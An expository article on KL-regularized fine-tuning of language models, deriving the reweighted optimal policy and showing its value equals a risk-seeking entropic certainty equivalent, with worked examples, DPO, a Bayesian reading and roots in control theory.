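# KL-regularized fine-tuning of language models as an entropic certainty equivalent

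## The fine-tuning objective and the idea of a certainty equivalent

KL-regularized fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text. Training tries to maximize an objective, which is the reward that the model's responses earn minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier version. The reward is a number that some scoring procedure assigns to each response. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. The highest value of the objective that any model can reach has the same form as a quantity from economics, the price that a risk-loving gambler would put on a lottery.

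### The model, the reward and the reference

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response y to the prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Here the policy π is the language model and its action is the whole response.

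The reward r(x, y) comes from human judgments in preference fine-tuning and from a program in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In preference fine-tuning, people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The probability that one response beats another is usually modeled as a logistic function of the difference between the scores the reward model assigns them (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Verifiable rewards don't require a reward model. A program compares a mathematical answer with the key, or runs code against its tests, and typically returns 1 or 0.

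The KL term penalizes departures from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref. This is usually the model produced by supervised training on example answers, which is also where the optimization starts, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes.

### Measuring and pricing the drift

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a given prompt,

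KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and fine-tuning has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for "yes" and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for "no". Weighting them by the fine-tuned policy's probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

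Fine-tuning normally uses the order shown in the formula, which machine-learning papers call the reverse KL. The penalty is large when a policy produces something to which the reference policy assigns almost no probability, and infinite if that probability is zero, but it is small when a policy stops producing something. For example, dropping "no" altogether gives a divergence of only log 2, or 0.693 nats. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of instability in this kind of training, attributes a loss of performance to this small penalty, since a policy can abandon valid lines of reasoning with little increase in the divergence.

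The KL-regularized objective puts the two quantities together:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over the prompts in the training set. The penalty weight β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. Suppose that "yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and β is 0.5.

| Policy's probability of "yes" | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference policy) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
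| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.716 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The "always yes" policy earns the most reward but scores lower than the 90% policy, because raising the probability of "yes" from 90% to 100% increases the divergence penalty more than the reward. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and "always yes" scores highest. At β = 2 the unchanged reference policy scores higher than both alternatives. For any positive β, the exact optimum is a reweighted copy of the reference policy, called the tilted policy. At the example's original β, it gives "yes" a probability of about 0.88.

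### Where the penalty came from

The objective first appeared in control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Kappen and Todorov in 2005 and 2007, under the name KL control. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the reference, and rewarded a second copy for following textbook rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They wrote the objective as expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying by c gives the form above with β = c.

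Jaques and colleagues added the penalty because they distrusted the reward. They knew that their rules captured only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and they wanted the model to get the rest from the songs. When they trained a comparison model on the rules alone, its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network, roughly what random picking among the 38 available actions would give. The models that took the original network into account stayed closer to it through three million training steps, and excessive repetition still fell from 63% of notes to almost none.

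Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied the idea at OpenAI to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. They trained a reward model on labelers' choices of the best of four responses, then trained the policy on the learned reward minus a penalty of β times the log-ratio. According to the paper, the penalty serves three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps responses varied, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it also had to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only their style, such as whether they were cheerful.

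Their settings illustrate the scale of β. They normalized the reward model to variance 1 over the reference policy's responses, so their β of 0.1 for news summaries penalized each nat of divergence by a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03. In the style tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, which was 10 nats for positive sentiment. This is a large divergence, since an average log-ratio of 10 means that a typical response had become about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference policy.

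### Who still uses it

The connection to risk holds only when β is positive, because its formulas divide by β. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out, the objective is just expected reward and no longer depends on the reference model. The connection therefore applies only to training pipelines that still use the KL penalty, and recent practice is split on whether to use it.

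The KL penalty is still standard when the reward is learned from preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in its account of RLHF because, as Ziegler and colleagues explained, a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Some specialist systems also keep the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, uses a positive β to discourage degraded language, broken formatting and exploitative outputs.

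Wang and colleagues list several published recipes for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards that leave out the KL term, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Lite PPO and Skywork-OR1. These recipes generally rely on clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by moving token probabilities away from the policy that generated the current batch. Clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't pull it back toward its starting point, so it isn't mathematically equivalent to the KL penalty. A KL term in a paper's formula is also weak evidence that the penalty was used in training. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, includes the term in its loss but lists its coefficient as 0.0.

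*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a single reinforcement-learning stage that covers reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. The stated objective keeps the β term, but DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better.

Other pipelines keep the penalty and move the reference. Wang and colleagues report that ProRL periodically resets the reference policy to a recent snapshot, because divergence from a fixed one eventually dominates the objective and training stalls after a few hundred steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar to keep a model rewarded for brevity from collapsing into stopping early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from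 Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in RLHF such resets beat both a smaller fixed β and a β that shrinks on a schedule. By the algebra behind its comparison, if every round of training reaches its optimum, i rounds with weight β and a fresh reference each time end at the same policy as one round with weight β/i against the original reference. Resets therefore weaken the tie to the original model even though β never changes.

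The penalty can also stabilize training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports controlled experiments with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. When the reward was sparse and arrived only at the end, training collapsed without the KL term. But those experiments started from scratch and penalized divergence from the policy that had produced the latest samples, so they give no evidence about anchoring to an older model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares two ways of preserving old abilities, a penalty toward the frozen base model and mixing a little earlier training data into reinforcement learning. Mixtures with at least 0.5% earlier data scored higher on a science benchmark, while the weaker KL penalties did better on coding accuracy.

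A positive β does not guarantee that training optimizes the stated objective, either. Exact KL divergence over all possible responses is impractical to compute, so software estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the common estimators and where programmers put them. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. A third arrangement, popularized by GRPO, puts a lower-variance estimator in the loss. It trained stably in the paper's tests, but its gradient is biased and does not optimize the intended objective. Results about the ideal optimum describe the target of such a run, but only approximately describe the model it produces.

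### Gambles and their cash value

A gamble is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached. For example, a gamble that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5, but people differ in how much guaranteed money they would take instead.

Expected utility theory describes the differences with a utility function u, which converts each outcome into a measure of how much the decision-maker values it. The decision-maker ranks gambles by their average utility, E[u(X)], where X is the random payoff. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount c with the same utility:

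u(c) = E[u(X)].

A risk-neutral decision-maker's certainty equivalent is the expected value, here 0.5. A risk-averse decision-maker has a concave utility function, which flattens as payoffs rise, and would accept a guaranteed payoff of less than 0.5 to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-seeking decision-maker has a convex utility function, which gives the upside more weight than the downside, so the certainty equivalent exceeds 0.5.

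Exponential utility can be risk-averse or risk-seeking, depending on its sign. The risk-seeking version is u(x) = exp(x/β), where β is now a positive number that sets how strongly the utility curves. At β = 0.5, heads has utility e² = 7.389 and tails has utility 1, for an average of 4.195. The sure amount with that utility is c = 0.5 × log 4.195 = 0.717, so this gambler would turn down a certain 0.70 to keep the coin flip.

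The risk-averse version is u(x) = −exp(−x/β). Heads now has utility −0.135 and tails has utility −1, so the average is −0.568 and c = −0.5 × log 0.568 = 0.283. This gambler would sell the flip for 0.30.

The general formulas are β log E[exp(X/β)] for the risk-seeking case and −β log E[exp(−X/β)] for the risk-averse one, and both are called the entropic certainty equivalent. A large β brings either value close to the average, while a small β brings the risk-seeking value close to the best possible outcome. For example, the same coin is worth 0.562 at β = 2 and 0.931 at β = 0.1. With exponential utility, unlike most utility functions, adding 10 to both payoffs raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 10, so the attitude to a gamble does not depend on how rich the gambler already is.

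The figure of 0.717 is also, to three decimals, the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach in the yes-or-no example, just above the 0.716 of the 90% policy. The reference policy there answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, which gives the same gamble, a fair coin flip between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. The match holds for any reference policy, any bounded reward and any positive β. It looks awkward because engineers added the penalty out of caution, yet the highest value is what a gambler who likes risk would assign to the gamble. However, the uncertainty in this example is about the model's own choice of answer, which training can change. Uncertainty about a user's reply or about whether a score is right is of a different kind. Does a model trained on this objective seek risk, and if so, about which kind of uncertainty?

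## The optimal policy reweights the reference model by exponentiated reward

For a single prompt, a few lines of algebra give both the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective and the exact amount by which any other policy falls below the maximum. We fix the prompt x and omit it from the formulas, writing π(y) for the probability of response y and r(y) for its reward.

### Deriving the tilted policy

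Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The sum now looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the weights in square brackets. Those weights don't usually add up to 1, however, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Their total is the partition function,

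Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

and dividing by it gives the tilted policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The weights in brackets therefore equal Z π*(y). Substituting this and taking the constant Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π = π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π gives −KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ 0. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the best achievable value is β log Z, the certainty equivalent that the next section examines.

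*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives essentially this derivation in an appendix. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same result from a more general equation, again using only the fact that KL divergences cannot be negative.

Any other policy π falls short of the best value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing this divergence from π*, a target that the reference policy, the reward and β determine before training begins. The KL term in the objective is different because it measures divergence from the reference policy. If a neural network cannot represent π* exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Across many prompts, each prompt x has its own Z(x) and tilted policy, and the overall shortfall is the average of the shortfalls on each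 prompt.

### When the result holds

The penalty weight β must be positive. If β were negative, the penalty would become a bonus for diverging from the reference model, and by the same algebra π* would minimize the objective.

Z must also be finite. Dymetman notes that it is whenever the set of possible responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. A maximum response length is enough, since it leaves only finitely many responses. If neither condition holds, there may be no best policy. Suppose that a reference model stops after each token with probability 1/2, that the reward is 1 per token and that β is 1. Responses of n tokens have a total probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so they contribute (e/2)ⁿ to Z. These contributions grow with n, so Z is infinite. Making responses longer can then raise the objective without limit, because each extra token adds 1 to the reward and at most log 2, or about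 0.693, to the penalty.

Finally, the policy cannot use any response to which the reference policy gives zero probability, since the penalty would be infinite. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same kind of objective to model decision-making in the brain, states this requirement. Language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so the requirement rarely matters for them. But a very unlikely response still needs a reward advantage that is large relative to β. If its reference probability is one in a trillion, it needs an advantage of 27.6β to become as likely as a response that the reference policy was nearly certain to give.

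### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Weight | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 20.086 | 1.004 | 0.421 |

Each weight is the reference probability times exp(reward). The weights add up to Z = 2.384, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.40 under the reference policy to 1.549 under the optimal policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.680, so the objective is 1.549 − 0.680 = 0.869, which equals log Z.

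Response C is one-fourteenth as likely as A under the reference model but 1.43 times as likely under the optimal policy, because its reward advantage of 3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. In general, each additional β of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e, whatever other responses are available.

Other policies give a lower objective. The unchanged reference policy gives 0.40. Maximizing the reward alone produces a policy that always answers C. Its reward is the full 3, but its penalty is log 20, or about 2.996, so its objective is only 0.004, which is worse than not training at all.

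The penalty weight determines how far the probabilities move:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.285 | 0.094 | 0.567 | 0.022 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.869 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 2.996 | 2.980 | 2.252 |

At β = 4 the policy stays close to the reference, while at β = 0.25 it puts almost all its probability on C. Response B has nearly the same probability at β = 4 and β = 1, but its probability rises and then falls in between. As β decreases, a response gains probability while its reward is above the policy's average reward and loses probability once the average exceeds its reward. The average reaches B's reward of 1 at β ≈ 1.54, where B's probability peaks at 0.313. Mild optimization can therefore make a decent response more likely even if strong optimization nearly eliminates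 it.

### Earlier versions of the formula

The exponential form was used in statistical physics long before language models existed. A system at temperature T occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T), in suitable units. By the Gibbs variational principle, this distribution minimizes average energy minus T times entropy, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The minimum is the system's free energy. Replacing energy with negative reward and T with β gives the fine-tuning problem with a uniform reference policy, which makes every response equally likely.

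With a uniform reference over k responses, the KL divergence is log k minus the policy's entropy, so the penalty rewards variety. The objective is then that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In the example at β = 1, a uniform reference would raise C's probability from 0.421 to 0.844, because C would no longer be penalized for being rare under the original model. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds that most maximum-entropy algorithms keep revising their target as their estimates of future reward change, whereas the target in KL-regularized fine-tuning stays fixed.

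In the 1970s the probabilists Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, who were studying the probabilities of rare events, established a formula that starts from the divergence instead of the reward. In the notation used here, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the largest value that E_π[f] − log E_ref[exp(f)] can take for any suitable function f, where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Choosing f = r/β and rearranging gives

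E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ β log Z,

so no policy can exceed the value that the tilted policy attains.

Control theory added an agent that acts. Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) studies systems that move continuously under random noise while a controller pushes them, with a penalty that grows with the square of the push. Its example is a drunken spider walking home. A sober spider should take the short route over a narrow bridge across a lake, but a drunken one, which sways at random, should walk around the lake.

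The equation for the lowest expected cost is normally nonlinear and hard to solve. Kappen wrote this cost as −λ log ψ, where λ is a positive constant, and obtained a linear equation for ψ. He traced the substitution back to Schrödinger. The solution ψ is the average of exp(−cost/λ) over the paths that the system would take without control. Kappen identified −λ log ψ as a free energy with temperature λ. When cost is negative reward, this has the same form as −β log Z.

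The method works only if noise and control act in the same directions and control is penalized less where there is more noise. Under that condition, the quadratic control cost equals λ times the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled paths. Kappen's λ therefore depends on the physical noise and the control cost, while an engineer fine-tuning a language model can set β freely.

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov made the KL divergence the explicit cost of control. A system jumps at random between a finite number of states, and a controller can rescale the probabilities of the jumps but cannot make an impossible jump possible. Todorov described the cost as a payment. Before each jump, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price for the one that occurs. The price is the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one, so the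 expected payment is the KL divergence. The best controller multiplies each original probability by exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from the next state onward, and renormalizes.

Todorov used Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for optimizing under constraints, whereas the derivation above needs only algebra. He wanted to speed up computation. The exponential transformation again made the equation for the best value linear, and a learning algorithm based on it outperformed standard Q-learning on the larger of two grid-world problems and matched it on the smaller one. In fine-tuning, the reference model corresponds to the uncontrolled system. Dymetman finds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the exponential form independently.

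### Direct preference optimization

Knowing the form of π* does not make it easy to compute. Z is a sum over all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of just 100 tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

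In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.869 for A, 0.131 for B and 2.131 for C. Adding log Z, which is 0.869, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Someone who knew only β and the two policies could work out that C's reward is 3 higher than A's, but not that A's reward is 0.

Preference data don't require that missing constant. The Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model of human comparisons, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. The two log-ratios are therefore enough to calculate that people would prefer C to A with probability σ(3), or 95%, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function.

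DPO therefore treats the language model itself as the reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimizes

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of comparisons. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or any sampling from the policy. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline without this weighting, it produced long repetitions of the word "when" in response to summarization prompts. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF, and its summaries and single-turn dialogue were as good or better.

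The cancellation also limits what can be learned from preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tilted policy. DPO's implied rewards can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but a response that scores 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

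*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss because the loss includes the reference model. This is accurate in the ideal case, when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to represent the optimum. With limited data the constraint can be weak. If a dataset contains only one comparison for a prompt, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so no finite gap minimizes it for any positive β. Early stopping and the limits of the network may hold the policy back in a real run, but the loss does not. The formula for π* is exact for a given reward, but a single comparison doesn't determine a finite reward.

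### The reference as a prior

The formula for the tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true) and renormalizes to get the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. On this view, fine-tuning updates the reference model's distribution on evidence about what people want.

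To make exp(r/β) a probability, Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for success and, with β set to 1, define the probability of success as exp(r). Any reward with an upper limit can meet the assumption, since subtracting a constant leaves π* unchanged. In the three-response example, subtracting 3 gives rewards of −3, −2 and 0, and success probabilities of 0.050, 0.135 and 1. A program could then draw responses from the reference model and keep each one with its success probability. It would keep about 12% of them, and those would follow the tilted policy exactly, with 29% A, 29% B and 42% C.

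This procedure is rejection sampling, and it reaches the same distribution as ideal fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. Korbak and colleagues use the connection to separate two questions that are combined in reinforcement learning: which distribution the model should follow, and how to approximate it. A bad result can come from a poor target or a poor approximation, which require different fixes. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is one way to approximate the target, called variational inference. It maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and at β = 1 that bound is the KL-regularized objective.

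The Bayesian reading also explains the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, even if the reward is a perfect measure of human preferences. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and see it as a flaw in the plain reward objective. A later section discusses whether a model should ever randomize among responses of unequal value. With the penalty, the model keeps whatever variety the evidence doesn't rule out. For successive rounds of training, Korbak's thesis treats the posterior from one round as the prior for the next. The exponents add, so resetting the reference acts like lowering β.

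However, the exponential likelihood is an assumption. It has a literal meaning when the reward is the log-probability of some event. If r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the tilted policy is exactly the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. At β = 0.1 the likelihood is that probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all approved the text. Most rewards, such as a reward model's score of 1.7, are not the log-probability of anything that someone observed, so calling them evidence adds no information beyond the score.

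When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, conditioning on correctness would eliminate wrong answers, but the exponential likelihood only makes them less probable. This is why the tilted policy in the previous section's yes-or-no example still answered "no" 12% of the time at β = 0.5. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that other likelihoods are possible. For example, to stop a model from swearing, they suggest a likelihood of 0 for text with curses and 1 for all other text, which removes the cursing without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining texts. Bayes' rule is valid with either likelihood, so it is no reason to prefer the exponential one. The exponential form comes from the KL-regularized objective, so the Bayesian reading interprets that objective but doesn't independently justify it.

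Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted policy may partly explain this growth. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly s√(2 KL). But this result describes the optimal policy at each β, and a training run need not pass through those optima.

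The paper's broadest claim is that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success. The claim about degenerate text now looks weaker, because several of the recipes for reasoning models in the previous section have no KL term and still train useful models on verifiable rewards. This doesn't affect the derivation of π*, but it shows that a language model can benefit from reinforcement learning without an explicit prior in the objective.

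## The optimal value as a certainty equivalent of the reference model's reward

Writing V for the best achievable value, β log Z, and spelling out Z gives

V = β log E_ref[ exp(r(y)/β) ].

The optimal value is the risk-seeking entropic certainty equivalent from the first section, with the reward as the payoff. The gamble is to draw one response from the reference policy and collect its reward. In the three-response example, it pays 0 with probability 70%, 1 with probability 25% and 3 with probability 5%, for an average of 0.40. At β = 1, the gamble's average exponential utility is Z = 2.384, and the sure payment with the same utility is log Z = 0.869. A gambler with this utility would therefore prefer the gamble to a certain 0.80.

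### Which gamble the formula prices

V is the certainty equivalent of the reward under the reference policy, not the trained policy. After ideal training, the model answers C 42% of the time and earns an average reward of 1.549. With the same risk preference, the certainty equivalent of the trained policy's reward is 2.254. V is far below that value, and it is below the trained policy's average reward by exactly the KL penalty of 0.680.

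The score of an individual policy also doesn't involve the exponential, which appears only when the optimal policy is substituted for π in the objective. Two policies with the same average reward and the same divergence from the reference model score equally, however much their rewards vary.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the optimal value for training with several reference models, where the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from each. The formula for V is the special case of one reference. With several, the gamble is a draw from the normalized geometric mean of their distributions, and the value includes a fixed deduction for their disagreement. Suppose one reference answers "yes" 90% of the time, another answers "yes" 10% of the time, and both have equal weight. The geometric mean is 0.3 for each answer, which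 normalizes to a fair coin, and the deduction is β log(1/0.6). If "yes" has reward 1, "no" has reward 0 and β is 0.5, the optimal value is 0.717 − 0.255 = 0.462. This is less than the coin's average reward of 0.5, whereas the optimal value with a single reference is never less than that reference's average reward.

### Bounds, limits and shifts

With one reference policy and a bounded reward, V lies between the reference policy's mean reward and r_max, the highest reward that policy can produce. The lower bound holds because the reference policy is itself a candidate and incurs no penalty, so its objective equals its mean reward. The upper bound holds because the penalty is never negative, so no policy's objective exceeds its mean reward, which is at most r_max.

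A higher β lowers the objective of every policy except the reference policy, so V never increases with β. The slope of V in β is minus the tilted policy's KL divergence from the reference. At β = 1 in the example, raising β by 0.01 lowers V by about 0.0068.

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so its average under the reference policy is close to 1 + E_ref[r]/β. Since log(1 + u) is close to u for small u, V approaches the mean reward, E_ref[r]. For small β, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response, which has probability p under the reference policy, achieves an objective of r_max − β log(1/p). V lies between this lower bound and r_max, so it approaches r_max as β shrinks to zero. In the example, at β = 0.25, the lower bound is 2.251 and the exact value is 2.252.

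Adding c to every reward multiplies every exp(r/β) by exp(c/β), so the value rises by exactly c, as the first section claimed. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011), which studies certainty equivalents of financial losses, notes that only the exponential kind and the plain average have this property.

Doubling the rewards in the example more than doubles V, from 0.869 to 3.123, because doubling the rewards at a fixed β has the same effect on the policy as halving β. The size of the bonus for risk therefore depends on the scale of the reward relative to β. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so a β of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the scores vary.

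### Mean, variance and skew

An expansion in powers of 1/β separates the bonus for risk into parts. Let t = 1/β, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the reference policy's averages of r, r² and r³. Then

E_ref[exp(tr)] = 1 + m₁t + m₂t²/2 + m₃t³/6 + …

Taking the logarithm with log(1 + u) = u − u²/2 + u³/3 − … and collecting powers of t gives

log E_ref[exp(tr)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …,

where κ₁ = m₁, κ₂ = m₂ − m₁² and κ₃ = m₃ − 3m₁m₂ + 2m₁³. These coefficients are the cumulants of the reward. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Cumulants of independent quantities add, and for a normal distribution all of them after the second are zero. Dividing the series by t gives

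V = mean + variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + …

In the three-response example the mean is 0.40, the variance is 0.54 and the third cumulant is 0.888.

| β | Mean | With variance | With third cumulant | Exact V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.468 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.818 | 0.869 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.48 | 3.848 | 2.252 |

The first three terms of the series are nearly exact at β = 4 and fall about 6% short of the value at β = 1. At β = 0.25 their sum exceeds the highest available reward, and adding more terms doesn't help because the series for this example converges only when β is above about 0.61. "Mean plus a bonus for variance" therefore describes V well only when the penalty is strong.

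If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed, the expansion has no terms beyond the variance, so the formula is exact. As the previous section showed, tilting then raises the average reward by variance/β. The KL penalty offsets half of that increase, leaving the variance/(2β) term in the expansion. This term is therefore the net gain from moving probability toward better responses. If every response earned the same reward, the variance would be zero and training could not improve the objective.

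*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this dependence on the whole distribution with ordinary expected utility, which ranks options by average utility alone.

### A chooser who pays for better odds

The same number has a second description, which involves no taste for risk:

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] = max over q of { E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ π_ref) }.

On the left, a gambler holds a ticket with fixed odds and values it by exponential utility. On the right, a risk-neutral chooser can replace the odds π_ref with any distribution q, subject to a penalty of β per nat of divergence. For the first section's coin at β = 0.5, the chooser raises the chance of winning from 50% to 88%. Subtracting the penalty of 0.164 from the new average payoff of 0.881 gives 0.717, the gambler's certainty equivalent.

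In fine-tuning the chooser is real, because training changes the probabilities of the responses. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) explain why such a chooser might face a penalty. They model a decision as a change from prior choice probabilities to final ones. They assume that the penalty for narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps and is higher for less probable results. Only a multiple of log(1/p) satisfies these assumptions, where p is the probability of the narrower set. They illustrate this with a gas molecule in a box, which takes work proportional to log(1/p) to push into a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature. Averaged over the final choices, the extra penalty is β times the KL divergence.

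Ortega and colleagues derive the same logarithm from random search. Someone who draws at random until hitting a target of probability p needs 1/p draws on average, so the cost is β times the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Rejection sampling gives this a concrete form. In the example at β = 1, the procedure from the previous section keeps about 12% of the reference policy's responses, so it needs 8.4 draws for each one it keeps. The logarithm of 8.4 is 2.13, which is the gap between the highest reward, 3, and V. In general,

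V = r_max − β log(expected number of draws).

On this reading, V is the value of having a decision to make. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes it as the guaranteed utility that would leave an agent indifferent between receiving that utility and making the remaining decisions itself, once a penalty for information processing is subtracted from the utility of deciding. V is still a certainty equivalent, but of an opportunity to choose, which the gambler's ticket does not offer.

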